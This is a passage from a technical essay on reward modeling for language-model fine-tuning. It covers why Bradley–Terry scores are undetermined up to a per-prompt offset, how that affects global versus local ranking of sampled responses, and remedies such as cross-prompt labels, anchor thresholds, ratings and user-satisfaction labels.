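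Direct evidence also shows that the training set with the highest mean reward isn't necessarily the best. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) compared four ways of choosing a subset of the generated responses for GRPO. The subset with the greatest variance in reward gave better results throughout training than the subset with the highest rewards. GRPO can learn from bad responses but best-of-sample fine-tuning can't, so developers can't simply use the same rule for fine-tuning. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a selection rule by the mean reward of the responses it selects.

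### More prompts for the same samples

Global ranking may have another benefit that the normal model leaves out. It needs only one response per prompt, so the same number of samples can cover $K$ times as many prompts. This matters if extra samples from the same prompt soon stop helping.

The RAFT runs with different values of $K$ suggest that they do. All of them used 2,048 prompts per round and started from a mean reward of 0.772.

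| $K$ | Responses per round | Final mean reward | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,384 | 2.180 | 1.408 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 2.251 | 1.479 |
| 32 | 65,536 | 2.329 | 1.557 |

Raising $K$ from 8 to 32 quadrupled the samples per round but increased the final gain by only 11%. Over the same range, Dong and colleagues' bound on the benefit of best-of-$K$ grows by 29%, and the expected maximum of $K$ normal draws grows by 45%. The final gain probably grew less because the loop runs for many rounds, so a policy trained with a smaller $K$ can catch up later.

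However, this is an argument for spreading samples over more prompts, which developers can also do under local ranking. With 65,536 samples per round, they could draw 8 responses to each of 8,192 prompts and keep the best response to each. They would get four times as many training examples as with $K = 32$, though each would be the best of only 8 responses instead of 32.

With global ranking, the retention rate no longer depends on the number of samples per prompt. Developers can draw one response to each prompt and still keep only the top 1/32 of the pool. Stricter selection brings diminishing returns here as well. Keeping the top $1/K$ makes no prompt–response pair more than $K$ times as likely as before, so one can show that Dong and colleagues' bound also limits the mean score under global ranking.

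Being able to skip prompts helps global ranking most when good responses are rare. Suppose the policy solves each problem in a set 5% of the time, and we sample $K = 32$ responses per problem. Each group of 32 contains 1.6 correct responses on average, but 19% of groups contain none ($0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$). Local ranking would still keep one response from each of these groups, so 19% of its training examples would be wrong. Global ranking would keep about 3% of all the responses, and 5% are correct, so all of its training examples would be correct.

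Developers can keep local ranking and still avoid training on poor responses by leaving out any prompt whose best response scores below a set minimum. When a program checks the answers, this means dropping prompts with no correct response. With a reward model, using the same minimum for every prompt requires scores that are comparable across prompts, much as global ranking does.

Other methods save samples before generation. In *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025), the policy answers each prompt in stages and stops once it has produced a correct response, so easy prompts use few samples and hard ones get more, up to a limit. If every attempt fails, the procedure looks for a correct response to the same prompt from an earlier training step. Global ranking also saves samples, but by passing over hard problems when easier ones supply enough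 high scores.

### The closest experiments

Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train a policy to adapt its answers to a user's profile. The policy wrote several responses to each question, a reward model scored and criticized them, and the policy revised its responses using the criticism. They trained the policy on all the original responses and a selection of the revised ones.

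When Zhu and colleagues ranked the revised responses within each question, a seven-billion-parameter policy won between 54.7% and 59.4% of comparisons with GPT-4o after adjusting for answer length, depending on the fraction they kept. When they kept the responses with the highest rewards in the whole batch, the win rate was 29%, compared with roughly 53% for ordinary PPO.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor result to an uneven choice of questions. In one batch of 128 questions, with half of the revised responses kept, 15 questions had all four of their revised responses selected and 17 had none. The other 96 had between one and three selected, so the imbalance was moderate. The 29% is also lower than the 38.5% of the supervised model from which the seven-billion-parameter runs started, so the run may have had some other problem. They don't state what fraction of the revised responses this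 run kept. The result counts against global ranking, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the rule does in general, and none of these runs used best-of-sample fine-tuning.

In the same experiments, choosing revised responses at random worked better than ranking them within each question, with win rates of 61% to 64%. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024) reports a similar result for PPO, where keeping only responses above a reward threshold worked less well than also keeping some random or low-scoring ones. PPO benefits from training on bad responses, so a ranking rule that removes them is at a disadvantage, whichever responses it compares.

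Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead compared the top 30% of a pool by raw score with the top 30% after reference centering, which subtracts from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. Ranking by centered score is close to ranking by advantage. Only 30% of the responses in either set were in both. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

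Two language models compared the resulting policies as judges, and each picked one over the other in only about 51% of comparisons. However, both policies also won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the untrained base model. The judges were unreliable, since they often changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Because training on either set had so little measurable effect, the experiment could hardly have detected a difference between the two selection rules.

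## Why within-prompt comparisons leave each prompt's score level undetermined

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss need not produce scores that are comparable across prompts, however many labels it learns from. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

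### Adding a different amount for each prompt

Take any reward $r$ and give each prompt an offset $c(x)$, where $c$ can be any function of the prompt:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

For two responses to the same prompt, the added amount cancels:

$$r'(x, y_w) - r'(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) + c(x) - r(x, y_l) - c(x) = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

The Bradley–Terry loss on a labelled pair depends only on this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ have the same loss on every dataset of such pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a proposition and concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. Collecting more of these labels can't determine the level, because $c(x)$ cancels in every comparison. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) restates the result from earlier work that comparisons identify the true reward "only up to a prompt-only additive shift".

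Pairwise accuracy (how often the preferred response scores higher) and every best-of-$K$ choice are also the same for $r$ and $r'$, because both depend only on the order of scores within a prompt.

Suppose the developers want $M$ responses from a pool, and someone decides in advance that $k_i$ of them should come from prompt $x_i$. If no two responses to a prompt tie, adding some constant $c(x_i)$ to that prompt's scores puts exactly $k_i$ of them above zero and the rest below. Global ranking then keeps exactly the responses that score above zero. So for any division of the training set among the prompts, some reward function produces that division and fits the preference labels exactly as well as $r$ does. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that the between-prompt share can likewise take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The labels therefore don't determine whether a reward model's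 share lies above or below the break-even values in the normal model.

Offsets can even affect choices within a prompt if developers combine several reward models. Suppose one model scores two responses 0 and 1, and another scores them 0.5 and −3. A cautious developer takes the lower score for each response, which gives 0 and −3, and picks the first response. If we add 5 to both of the second model's scores, the lower scores become 0 and 1, and the developer picks the second response, although neither model's prediction about the pair has changed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for groups of five reward models. It calls the median and the minimum meaningless if the models have different offsets, and it adds a small penalty to the loss to set the level. Averaging the models' scores doesn't affect local ranking in this way, because the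 offsets then add the same amount to every response's score.

### Comparisons as links

The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each prompt–response pair and a line between any two points that a labeller has compared. Each line gives information about one difference in score, and differences add up along a chain of lines. If response A scores 1 above B, and B scores 0.5 above C, then A scores 1.5 above C even if nobody compared A with C. If no chain joins two points, the comparisons don't determine their relative level, because adding a constant to every score in one connected group leaves all the differences within that group unchanged.

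Statisticians usually apply the Bradley–Terry model to data in which everything is connected, such as the results of a sports league or a chatbot arena. In an arena, the points are language models, and people vote between the answers of two models at a time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe an arena with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. Such data leave only one constant undetermined, and analysts can set it by convention. For example, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, shifts all the models' scores so that they sum to zero.

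The usual reward-model datasets contain no comparisons between responses to different prompts, so each prompt's responses form a separate group. The HH-RLHF training set has about 112,000 labelled pairs. If all the prompts are different, these pairs form 112,000 groups of two, and a different constant can be added to the scores in each group without changing how its responses compare. When labellers rank nine responses to a prompt, as some did for InstructGPT, they add 36 comparisons within one group but don't connect it to any other. Identical wording doesn't connect groups either, because "I can't help with that" may be a good reply to one prompt and a bad reply to another, so it counts as two separate responses. Connecting all 112,000 groups would take at least 111,999 comparisons between responses to different prompts.

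Developers often subtract one constant from all the scores, but this doesn't join the groups. Dong and colleagues did so to bring the starting policy's average reward close to zero, which makes PPO more stable. If $m$ is the constant, the difference between responses to two different prompts becomes

$$\big(r(x_1, y_1) + c(x_1) - m\big) - \big(r(x_2, y_2) + c(x_2) - m\big) = r(x_1, y_1) - r(x_2, y_2) + c(x_1) - c(x_2)$$

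The constant $m$ disappears, but the offsets remain. In the earlier example with an offset of 3 on prompt A, the mean of all eight scores is about 2.14. Subtracting it changes A's two best scores from 3.6 and 3.9 to about 1.46 and 1.76, and B's from 1.1 and 1.5 to about −1.04 and −0.64. Global ranking still takes both responses from A. One subtraction is enough in an arena, which has only one free constant, but it leaves 111,999 free constants in HH-RLHF.

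The constants that Dong and colleagues needed also show that preference labels only loosely constrain even the overall score level. They subtracted 4.82 from the scores of a reward model with three billion parameters and 14.4 from those of one with 13 billion. Both models were trained on the same comparisons with the same loss, but the larger one scored the starting policy's responses almost 10 points higher.

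### When a gap of 1 means different things

Differences between scores can also be hard to compare across prompts. Suppose labellers agree easily about factual questions but have different tastes in poetry. A poem that is much better than its alternative may then win no more votes than a factual answer that is only slightly better than its alternative.

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for such a difference. As Sun and colleagues spell out, the usual derivation supposes that each response has a fixed true quality, which every labeller perceives with some personal error. It also supposes that the difference between two errors follows the same distribution for all prompts. If the errors instead have a size $b_x$ that depends on the prompt, the chance of a preference is

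$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q(x, y_1) - q(x, y_2)}{b_x}\right)$$

where $q$ is the true quality. A reward model that fits these preferences perfectly must absorb $b_x$ into its scores:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{q(x, y)}{b_x} + c(x)$$

If two responses differ in quality by 1 and $b_x = 0.5$, as it might be for a factual question, their scores differ by 2 and about 88% of labellers prefer the better one. If $b_x = 2$, as it might be for a poem, the same quality gap gives a score gap of 0.5, and about 62% of labellers prefer the better one. Conversely, a score gap of 1 means a quality gap of 0.5 on the factual question and 2 on the poem.

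Adding 5 to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, but doubling them changes the predicted preferences and therefore the loss. Enough labels would therefore fix the score gaps within each prompt, though not the prompt's score level. The labels still can't show whether a wide gap comes from a large difference in quality or from labellers who agree with one another. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers is an average, so it doesn't show how agreement varied from prompt to prompt.

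Local ranking is unaffected, but global ranking takes more responses from prompts with a wide spread of scores, which here are the ones on which labellers agree. Removing the offsets doesn't fix this. Suppose the best factual answer is 0.5 better than the policy's average on its prompt, and the best poem is 1.5 better than the average on its prompt. With the values of $b_x$ above, the factual answer scores 1 above its prompt's average and the poem scores 0.75 above its prompt's average. Ranking by advantage would put the factual answer first, although the poem is the larger improvement.

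Real reward models also estimate the score gaps between responses to the same prompt inaccurately. Dong and colleagues compared their three-billion-parameter reward model's predicted preferences with actual labels and found that the model was overconfident where it predicted a strong preference.

### The term that direct preference optimization drops

The same offset appears in the derivation of DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the expected value of the penalized reward $\tilde r$ described earlier, in which $\beta$ weights the penalty for moving away from the initial model $\pi_0$. For a given reward $r$, the best policy under this objective is

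$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy raises the probability of high-reward responses, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding an offset $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to the reward multiplies both the exponential and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy, so finding that policy does not require knowing the offsets.

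Scale does matter here, as it does when developers rank responses by $\tilde r$. If the noise varies by prompt, the reward contains $q/b_x$, so the effective penalty weight becomes $\beta b_x$. Training then moves the policy further from the initial model on prompts where labellers agree.

To get from the policy back to the reward, Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

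Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore leaves out $\beta \log Z(x)$ and adjusts the policy directly, using only the first term, called the implicit reward, in the Bradley–Terry loss.

The missing term can account for the entire difference in reward between two prompts. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the initial model has two equally likely responses to each prompt. The true rewards are 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 10 and 11 for the second. For the first prompt, $\log Z = \log\big((1 + e)/2\big) \approx 0.62$, so the implicit rewards of the ideal policy are about −0.62 and 0.38. For the second, $\log Z \approx 10.62$, so the implicit rewards are the same as for the first, even though the true rewards are ten points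 higher.

The implicit reward has a definite level for each prompt, unlike a reward that preference labels determine only up to an offset. That level comes from the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, not from anyone's judgment of the responses. Developers who ranked a whole pool of responses by implicit reward would be ranking them by how much training had raised their probability, so a good response that the initial model already wrote most of the time could score close to zero.

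### RAFT's noise test

An offset that leaves the best policy unchanged can still make that policy harder to find. Rafailov and colleagues note that unless another term cancels the offset, the policy gradient can have high variance, which makes learning unstable. In an appendix to the December version of *RAFT*, Dong and colleagues tested how such offsets affect RAFT and PPO.

Combining reward models gives a practical reason to expect score shifts that apply to a whole prompt. The developers of Llama 2 and GPT-4 used classifiers and hand-written rules to combine separate reward models for goals such as helpfulness and safety. If a classifier puts a prompt in the wrong category, the wrong reward model may score all the responses to it.

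To imitate this, Dong and colleagues gave each prompt a 0.2 probability of having its scores disturbed. For each disturbed prompt, they drew a shift of −0.75, −0.25, 0.5 or 1 and added noise to its responses' scores, with the shift as the mean and a variance of 1. In a second condition they drew the shifts separately for each response, and in a third they added noise with a mean of zero to every score. They trained one policy with local-ranking RAFT, using 32 samples per prompt, and another with PPO. They measured progress by the undisturbed reward.

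RAFT's training curves stayed close to those from the run without noise. PPO converged much more slowly, reached a lower true reward, and ended up at a different model when the noise had a nonzero mean. Dong and colleagues attribute this to PPO's use of the size of each reward, which lets any disturbance affect both the policy and the critic, the part of PPO that estimates expected rewards.

The invariance proof explains only part of RAFT's stability. A shift common to all 32 responses can't change which one scores highest, but separate noise on each response can. Dong and colleagues argue that when noise makes RAFT pick the wrong response, that response is still much better than the policy's average. The shifts were also modest, never larger than the noise's standard deviation of 1. The comparison with PPO involves more than sensitivity to offsets. PPO drew only one response per prompt and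 had no group to compare it with, so shifting a prompt was the same as shifting a response. Dong and colleagues did not run global ranking, so the test supports the choice of local ranking but doesn't show how much the offsets would have degraded global ranking.

### From "undetermined" to "meaningless"

Dong and colleagues go further than the algebra when they call comparisons across prompts meaningless. They give their reason in a sentence, but the full argument needs several steps:

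1. Labellers compare only responses to the same prompt.
2. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between such responses.
3. The labels therefore don't favor any set of offsets over any other.
4. If the labels don't favor any value of a quantity, its value in the trained model carries no information.
5. Comparing scores across prompts is therefore meaningless.

The description of the labels is correct for the usual datasets, and the algebra shows that the labels don't favor any offsets. The inference from this to "no information" is doubtful. It would hold if developers fitted a separate, unrelated score to every response, but they don't train reward models that way. With one label per pair, that method would fail because the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two scores grew, so the best fit would put them infinitely far apart.

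Sun and colleagues describe a reward model that computes an embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt and response together, and learns one function from embeddings to scores. Because the same parameters score every response to every prompt, what the model learns from comparisons on one prompt affects its scores on all the others, including their level.

Training on within-prompt comparisons can still produce differences in score level between prompts that reflect real differences in answer quality. A reward model's last layer computes $r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + a$, where $h$ is the embedding, $w$ is a list of weights and $a$ is a constant. With the rest of the network held fixed, each labelled pair moves $w$ in the direction of $h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)$. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because labellers prefer correct answers,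 training gives this number a weight of, say, 2, which applies to every prompt. If the policy answers 90% of questions about capital cities correctly but only 20% of requests for proofs, this part of the score averages 1.8 on the capitals and 0.4 on the proofs, even though nobody compared a capital with a proof.

The same mechanism can also carry length bias into the offset. If the model learns to add 0.01 per word, a 400-word essay gets 4 points for its length and a ten-word answer gets 0.1. A number in the embedding that depends only on the prompt, such as one that encodes its topic, cancels in every comparison, so the labels don't correct its weight. The weight stays near its starting value, but the number still contributes to the offset. A learned offset can therefore combine real differences in quality, biases learned within prompts and the effects of weights that training left almost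 unchanged.

There is another reason not to conclude that a prompt's score level carries no information just because the training labels leave it undetermined. The labels don't directly fix the scores used in best-of-$K$ either, since those scores are for new responses that no labeller has ever compared with anything. People trust these scores only because reward models generalize from one example to another, and that generalization is imperfect. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, yet two models built on separately pre-trained networks picked different winners from 16 responses more than half of the time. But few would call best-of-$K$ meaningless because of this.

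Held-out preference pairs can test generalization within a prompt, but they can't test the offset $c(x)$, because it cancels from those pairs too. Sun and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how smooth the true reward is, a reward network's predicted preferences approach the true ones as the number of labels grows. But if all the comparisons are within prompts, even perfect predictions leave the offsets undetermined.

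Shared parameters therefore let offsets carry information about quality, but they don't guarantee it. Testing whether a particular reward model's offsets do so requires quality judgments that are comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found signs, on human-rated responses, that learned offsets do carry some information.

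## What makes scores for different prompts comparable

Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine the overall level of that prompt's scores. Developers can set this level either by training the reward model on labels that carry information about it or by adjusting the scores afterwards using other responses to the same prompt. These methods don't all serve the same purpose, because a higher score for one prompt than for another can mean at least three things.

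### Three meanings of a higher score

A score can measure a response's quality on a common standard, so that a 4 is better than a 3 even when the prompts differ. It can instead measure how much better the response is than what the policy usually writes for that prompt, or the chance that people would prefer it to a reference response written for the same prompt by the policy or another model.

This example uses three responses: a thank-you note, a mathematical proof, and an honest "I can't know that" to a question about what someone's great-grandmother ate on a certain day in 1911. The figures below are hypothetical, with quality on a scale from 0 to 4. The references come from a stronger model that writes good notes and usually completes the proof but, like the policy, tends to make up an answer about the meal.

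| Response | Quality | Policy's average quality | Advantage | Chance of beating a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good thank-you note | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Proof with one small gap | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Honest reply about the meal | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 90% |

The note has the highest quality, the proof has the largest advantage, and the honest reply is the most likely to beat a reference. No pair is ordered the same way under all three meanings. The proof ranks above the note only by advantage, the note ranks above the honest reply only by quality, and the honest reply ranks above the proof only by chance of winning.

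When the right answer is a short refusal, as with a request for help with a crime, it is harder to score on a common standard. A one-line refusal might deserve 0.5 for its usefulness to the person asking, but it deserves a 4 if the score measures whether the model did what it should. Setting a common standard requires choosing between these criteria. The choice hardly affects the advantage if the policy always refuses in nearly the same words, because the advantage is then about 0 under either one. The chance of winning depends on the reference model, and is about 50% if that model refuses too, or close to 100% if it gives criminal instructions and the judges disapprove.

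The honest reply raises the same difficulty. A rater could give it 1.5 because the user learns little, or 4 because no response could do better. Under the annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators should prefer the response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. This rule determines which of two responses to the question is better, but not how the better one compares with a thank-you note.

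### Preference labels across prompts

The most direct remedy is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss then depends on $r(x_1, y_1) - r(x_2, y_2)$. A prompt-dependent offset $c(x)$ no longer cancels, because it changes this difference by $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$.

Sun and colleagues recommend these labels for another reason, which is that they may contain fewer mistakes. Annotators often err when two responses are close in quality, and two random responses from one model to one prompt often are. Sun and colleagues first assume that the true rewards for each prompt follow a normal distribution, with a mean and variance that can differ between prompts. They then prove that the expected gap is at least as large across prompts as within them:

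$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\big|r(x_1, y_1) - r(x_2, y_2)\big|$$

In the earlier model with a prompt effect and a response effect, the difference between two scores has variance $2(1-s)\sigma^2$ within a prompt and $2\sigma^2$ across prompts. If the between-prompt share $s$ is one half, the average gap is therefore about 41% larger across prompts than within a prompt.

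A second theorem shows that, under two assumptions, labels across prompts are correct at least as often as labels within prompts, because the gaps tend to be larger. The first assumption is that the rewards for every prompt follow distributions of the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, which need not be normal. The second is that annotators' accuracy rises with the gap, steeply at first and then more slowly. If accuracy follows the Bradley–Terry curve and the gaps have a variance of 1, annotators put about 67% of the pairs in the right order. Cross-prompt pairs have twice that variance when $s$ is one half, which raises the share to about 73%.

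The theorem's weak point is its assumption that accuracy depends only on the size of the gap. A teacher can probably compare two proofs more reliably than a proof and a thank-you note, even if the true gaps are equal. In the example with a share of one half, the gain disappears once comparing unlike prompts makes annotators' perception errors 1.41 times as large. The theorem does not establish whether people's errors grow by more or less than that.

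The experiments don't resolve this either, because no people took part. Sun and colleagues replaced human judges with public reward models, which they called "golden", and added simulated mistakes to those models' judgments. They trained reward models on 40,000 labelled pairs for each of six base models and two datasets, one about helpful responses and one about harmless ones. In best-of-$K$ selection, the reward models trained on cross-prompt labels chose responses that the golden models scored higher.

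Further tests showed that cross-prompt labels help most when the responses compared for each prompt vary little in quality. From ten responses to each prompt, Sun and colleagues took either the two in the middle of the ranking or the best and the worst. With the middle pairs, same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt labels from the same responses helped considerably. With the extreme pairs, cross-prompt labels helped much less but did no evident harm. Randomly drawn pairs had gaps about as small as the middle pairs, so the larger gain may be typical.

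A golden model can compare a note with a proof by subtracting one score from the other. But if it was itself trained on within-prompt comparisons, its cross-prompt labels would include its own arbitrary offsets. Best-of-$K$ selection wouldn't reveal this, since offsets don't affect it. The experiments therefore support using cross-prompt labels to improve local ranking, but they don't show whether those labels make scores suitable for global ranking.

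If humans scored the responses, the meaning of their scores would depend on the question they were asked. Annotators asked "Which response is better?" would have to apply a common standard, while those asked "Which response beats what you would expect for its prompt?" would judge something closer to advantage. It may help to compare responses only across similar prompts. Sun and colleagues describe an alignment method, RPO, that compares responses to identical and similar questions and weights the comparisons by similarity. A chain of easy comparisons could in principle link a note to a proof, but the errors would add up. If they were independent and equal in size, nine links would give three times the error of one.

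### Two absolute thresholds

Annotators can also judge one response at a time against a fixed bar. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two such judgments, which they call anchors, to ordinary preference data. Their reward model gives each response two numbers, the mean $r(x,y)$ of the value that different people place on it and the standard deviation $s(x,y)$ of those values. If the values follow normal distributions, the chance that $y_1$ wins is

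$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2 + s(x,y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Preferences alone can't uniquely determine both the mean and standard deviation functions. Fang and colleagues show that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. When all comparisons are within prompts, the constant and the multiplier can also differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predictions.

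The anchors remove this freedom. Let $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ be two thresholds that apply to every prompt, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that a response's value reaches each of them. Writing $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ gives two equations, $r - \tau_1 = s z_1$ and $r - \tau_2 = s z_2$, with the solution

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a poem above the lower threshold and 31% place it above the upper one, then $z_1 \approx 1$ and $z_2 \approx -0.5$, so $s \approx 1.33$ and $r \approx 0.33$. If the figures for a factual answer are 98% and 50%, then $s \approx 1$ and $r \approx 1$. People rate the factual answer higher on average and disagree about it less. Preference labels within prompts could not separate the difference in average rating from the difference in disagreement.

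For training, Fang and colleagues sort each response into one of three classes: below both thresholds, between them, or above both. They add the loss for predicting the class to the preference loss, with a weight $\lambda$. In simulations, the model with anchors recovered the true means and variances, while models trained only on preferences did not.

The scores then measure quality on a common standard, which is only as good as the source of the anchor labels. Existing preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues generate them with an external reward model or a language model judge. They subtract one mean from every external score and set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the pooled results. Subtracting a single mean doesn't remove prompt offsets. If the external scorer rates all thank-you notes too highly, they will fill the top class and the new model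 will learn the same error.

Anchor labels from a single scorer also differ from those in the proof. The proof uses the fraction of people who would place a response above each threshold, whereas comparing one score with a threshold gives only a yes or a no. The learned standard deviation may then partly reflect how hard the scorer is to predict rather than how much people disagree. On four datasets with divided preferences, the method did better than the alternatives in PPO training and best-of-$K$ selection, but neither test involved selecting responses across prompts.

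### Ratings on a fixed scale

Rating every response on one scale gives more detail than two thresholds. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the regression models learn to predict helpfulness from 0 to 4 by minimizing the squared error. For $n$ responses to one prompt, with scores $r_j$, ratings $h_j$ and errors $e_j = r_j - h_j$, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split this loss into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

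where a bar marks the average over the prompt's responses. The first part depends only on differences within the prompt. The second is the squared error in the prompt's level, which the Bradley–Terry loss lacks. If two responses have ratings of 1 and 3 and the model scores them 4 and 6, the gap is exactly right, yet the squared error is 9. All of it comes from the level.

According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, developers selecting fine-tuning data can filter regression scores either by an absolute threshold or by taking the best of, say, ten responses to a prompt, but should filter Bradley–Terry scores only the second way. The paper's best reward model started from one trained to predict ratings between 0 and 4, and its last stage of training used a Bradley–Terry loss. It gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65, so a scale learned at one stage can disappear at the next. Part of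 the wider range may come from a final step that moved the model's weights further in the direction they had moved during training.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also points out that a response this model scores at −15 is equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one in its pair, and concludes that such a score means nothing in isolation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect measure of quality would have a score at which the two are equally likely, since a middling response is preferred on hard prompts and rejected on easy ones. A better reason to distrust a score in isolation is that nothing constrains the offset.

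Regression produces comparable scores only if the raters share a standard. A rater who is one point stricter than the others adds an offset of −1 to the scores for every prompt they grade alone. A rater who becomes stricter over a long day adds an offset that depends on the order in which they grade the prompts. Averaging several raters' scores reduces these individual differences but can't remove a habit they all share, such as grading thank-you notes generously because little can go wrong with them.

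HelpSteer and its successor, HelpSteer2, both rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that 26% of the variation in these ratings lies between prompts in HelpSteer's validation set and almost none in HelpSteer2's. They can't identify the cause, because the datasets differ in the source of the responses, the raters and the procedure. HelpSteer2's annotators saw two responses side by side and rated both before stating a preference, which may have led them to rate each response relative to the other. If so, a 4 partly means "the better of these two", and the model learns less about how prompts compare.

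Ratings are also coarse. When two HelpSteer2 responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A threshold applied directly to these ratings would treat both responses the same, but a model's predicted ratings are continuous and can separate them.

The preference data behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* contained some information about levels too, because annotators could mark both responses as invalid. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco, and both responses are wrong. Marking them invalid places both below some minimum, much like an anchor label. The final dataset leaves these verdicts out because a pairwise loss can't use them.

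### Users' own satisfaction

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) use people's replies to chatbots to rate the chatbots' responses, instead of hiring raters. They take conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and have a language model sort the user's message after each response into explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. They drop the neutral messages and number the other levels from 1 to 4, which gives about 186,000 labelled responses.

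The reward model learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about each response, namely whether the user's satisfaction $\ell$ is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Its score is

$$R(x,y) = 1 + P(\ell > 1) + P(\ell > 2) + P(\ell > 3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the expected level. Researchers call this ordinal regression. Its training loss uses the order of the levels without assuming they are equally spaced, although the score formula counts each step as one point. As with ratings, each label belongs to a single response, so the overall level of a prompt's scores affects the loss.

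Peng and colleagues tested scores across prompts on 948 responses from conversations held out of training. They measured how often a response with positive feedback scored higher than one with negative feedback, comparing pairs from anywhere in the set. This test is more relevant to global ranking than RewardBench. Their model did clearly better on it than the reward models trained with a Bradley–Terry loss.

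However, the test favors their model in two ways. The test labels came from the same procedure as its training labels, followed by a manual check, while the other models were trained on different kinds of judgment. A model can also do well without assessing the quality of the response. Suppose half of the requests are for code and half for recipes, and users complain about 80% of the code but only 20% of the recipes. A model that scores every recipe above every piece of code would rank the satisfied user's response higher 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Such a model predicts which requests tend to end in complaints, but it couldn't choose between two recipes.

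Users often react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, so their satisfaction also differs from the quality of the response in these cases. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such complaints and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. Without this correction, the four-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy at scoring justified refusals higher fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at scoring helpful answers to harmless requests higher rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, because it had learned to give refusals in general low scores. Both accuracies concern pairs of responses to the same prompt, but these low scores would also push correct refusals down in a global ranking.

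An honest reply to an unanswerable question could suffer in the same way, since the user still doesn't get an answer. The levels may also drift, as raters' standards do. Someone who expected a flawless thank-you note may complain about one clumsy phrase, while someone who expected no proof at all may be grateful for a flawed one. Satisfaction would then measure improvement over the user's expectations as well as quality. The labels also come only from the minority of users who react. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

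### Subtracting a baseline or taking a quantile

Developers who already have a reward model can leave it as it is and change its scores. In reference centering, they subtract the average score of $m$ reference responses $y'_1, \ldots, y'_m$:

$$r_{\text{centered}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(x, y'_j)$$

They can also replace the score with its quantile, the fraction of the reference responses that score lower:

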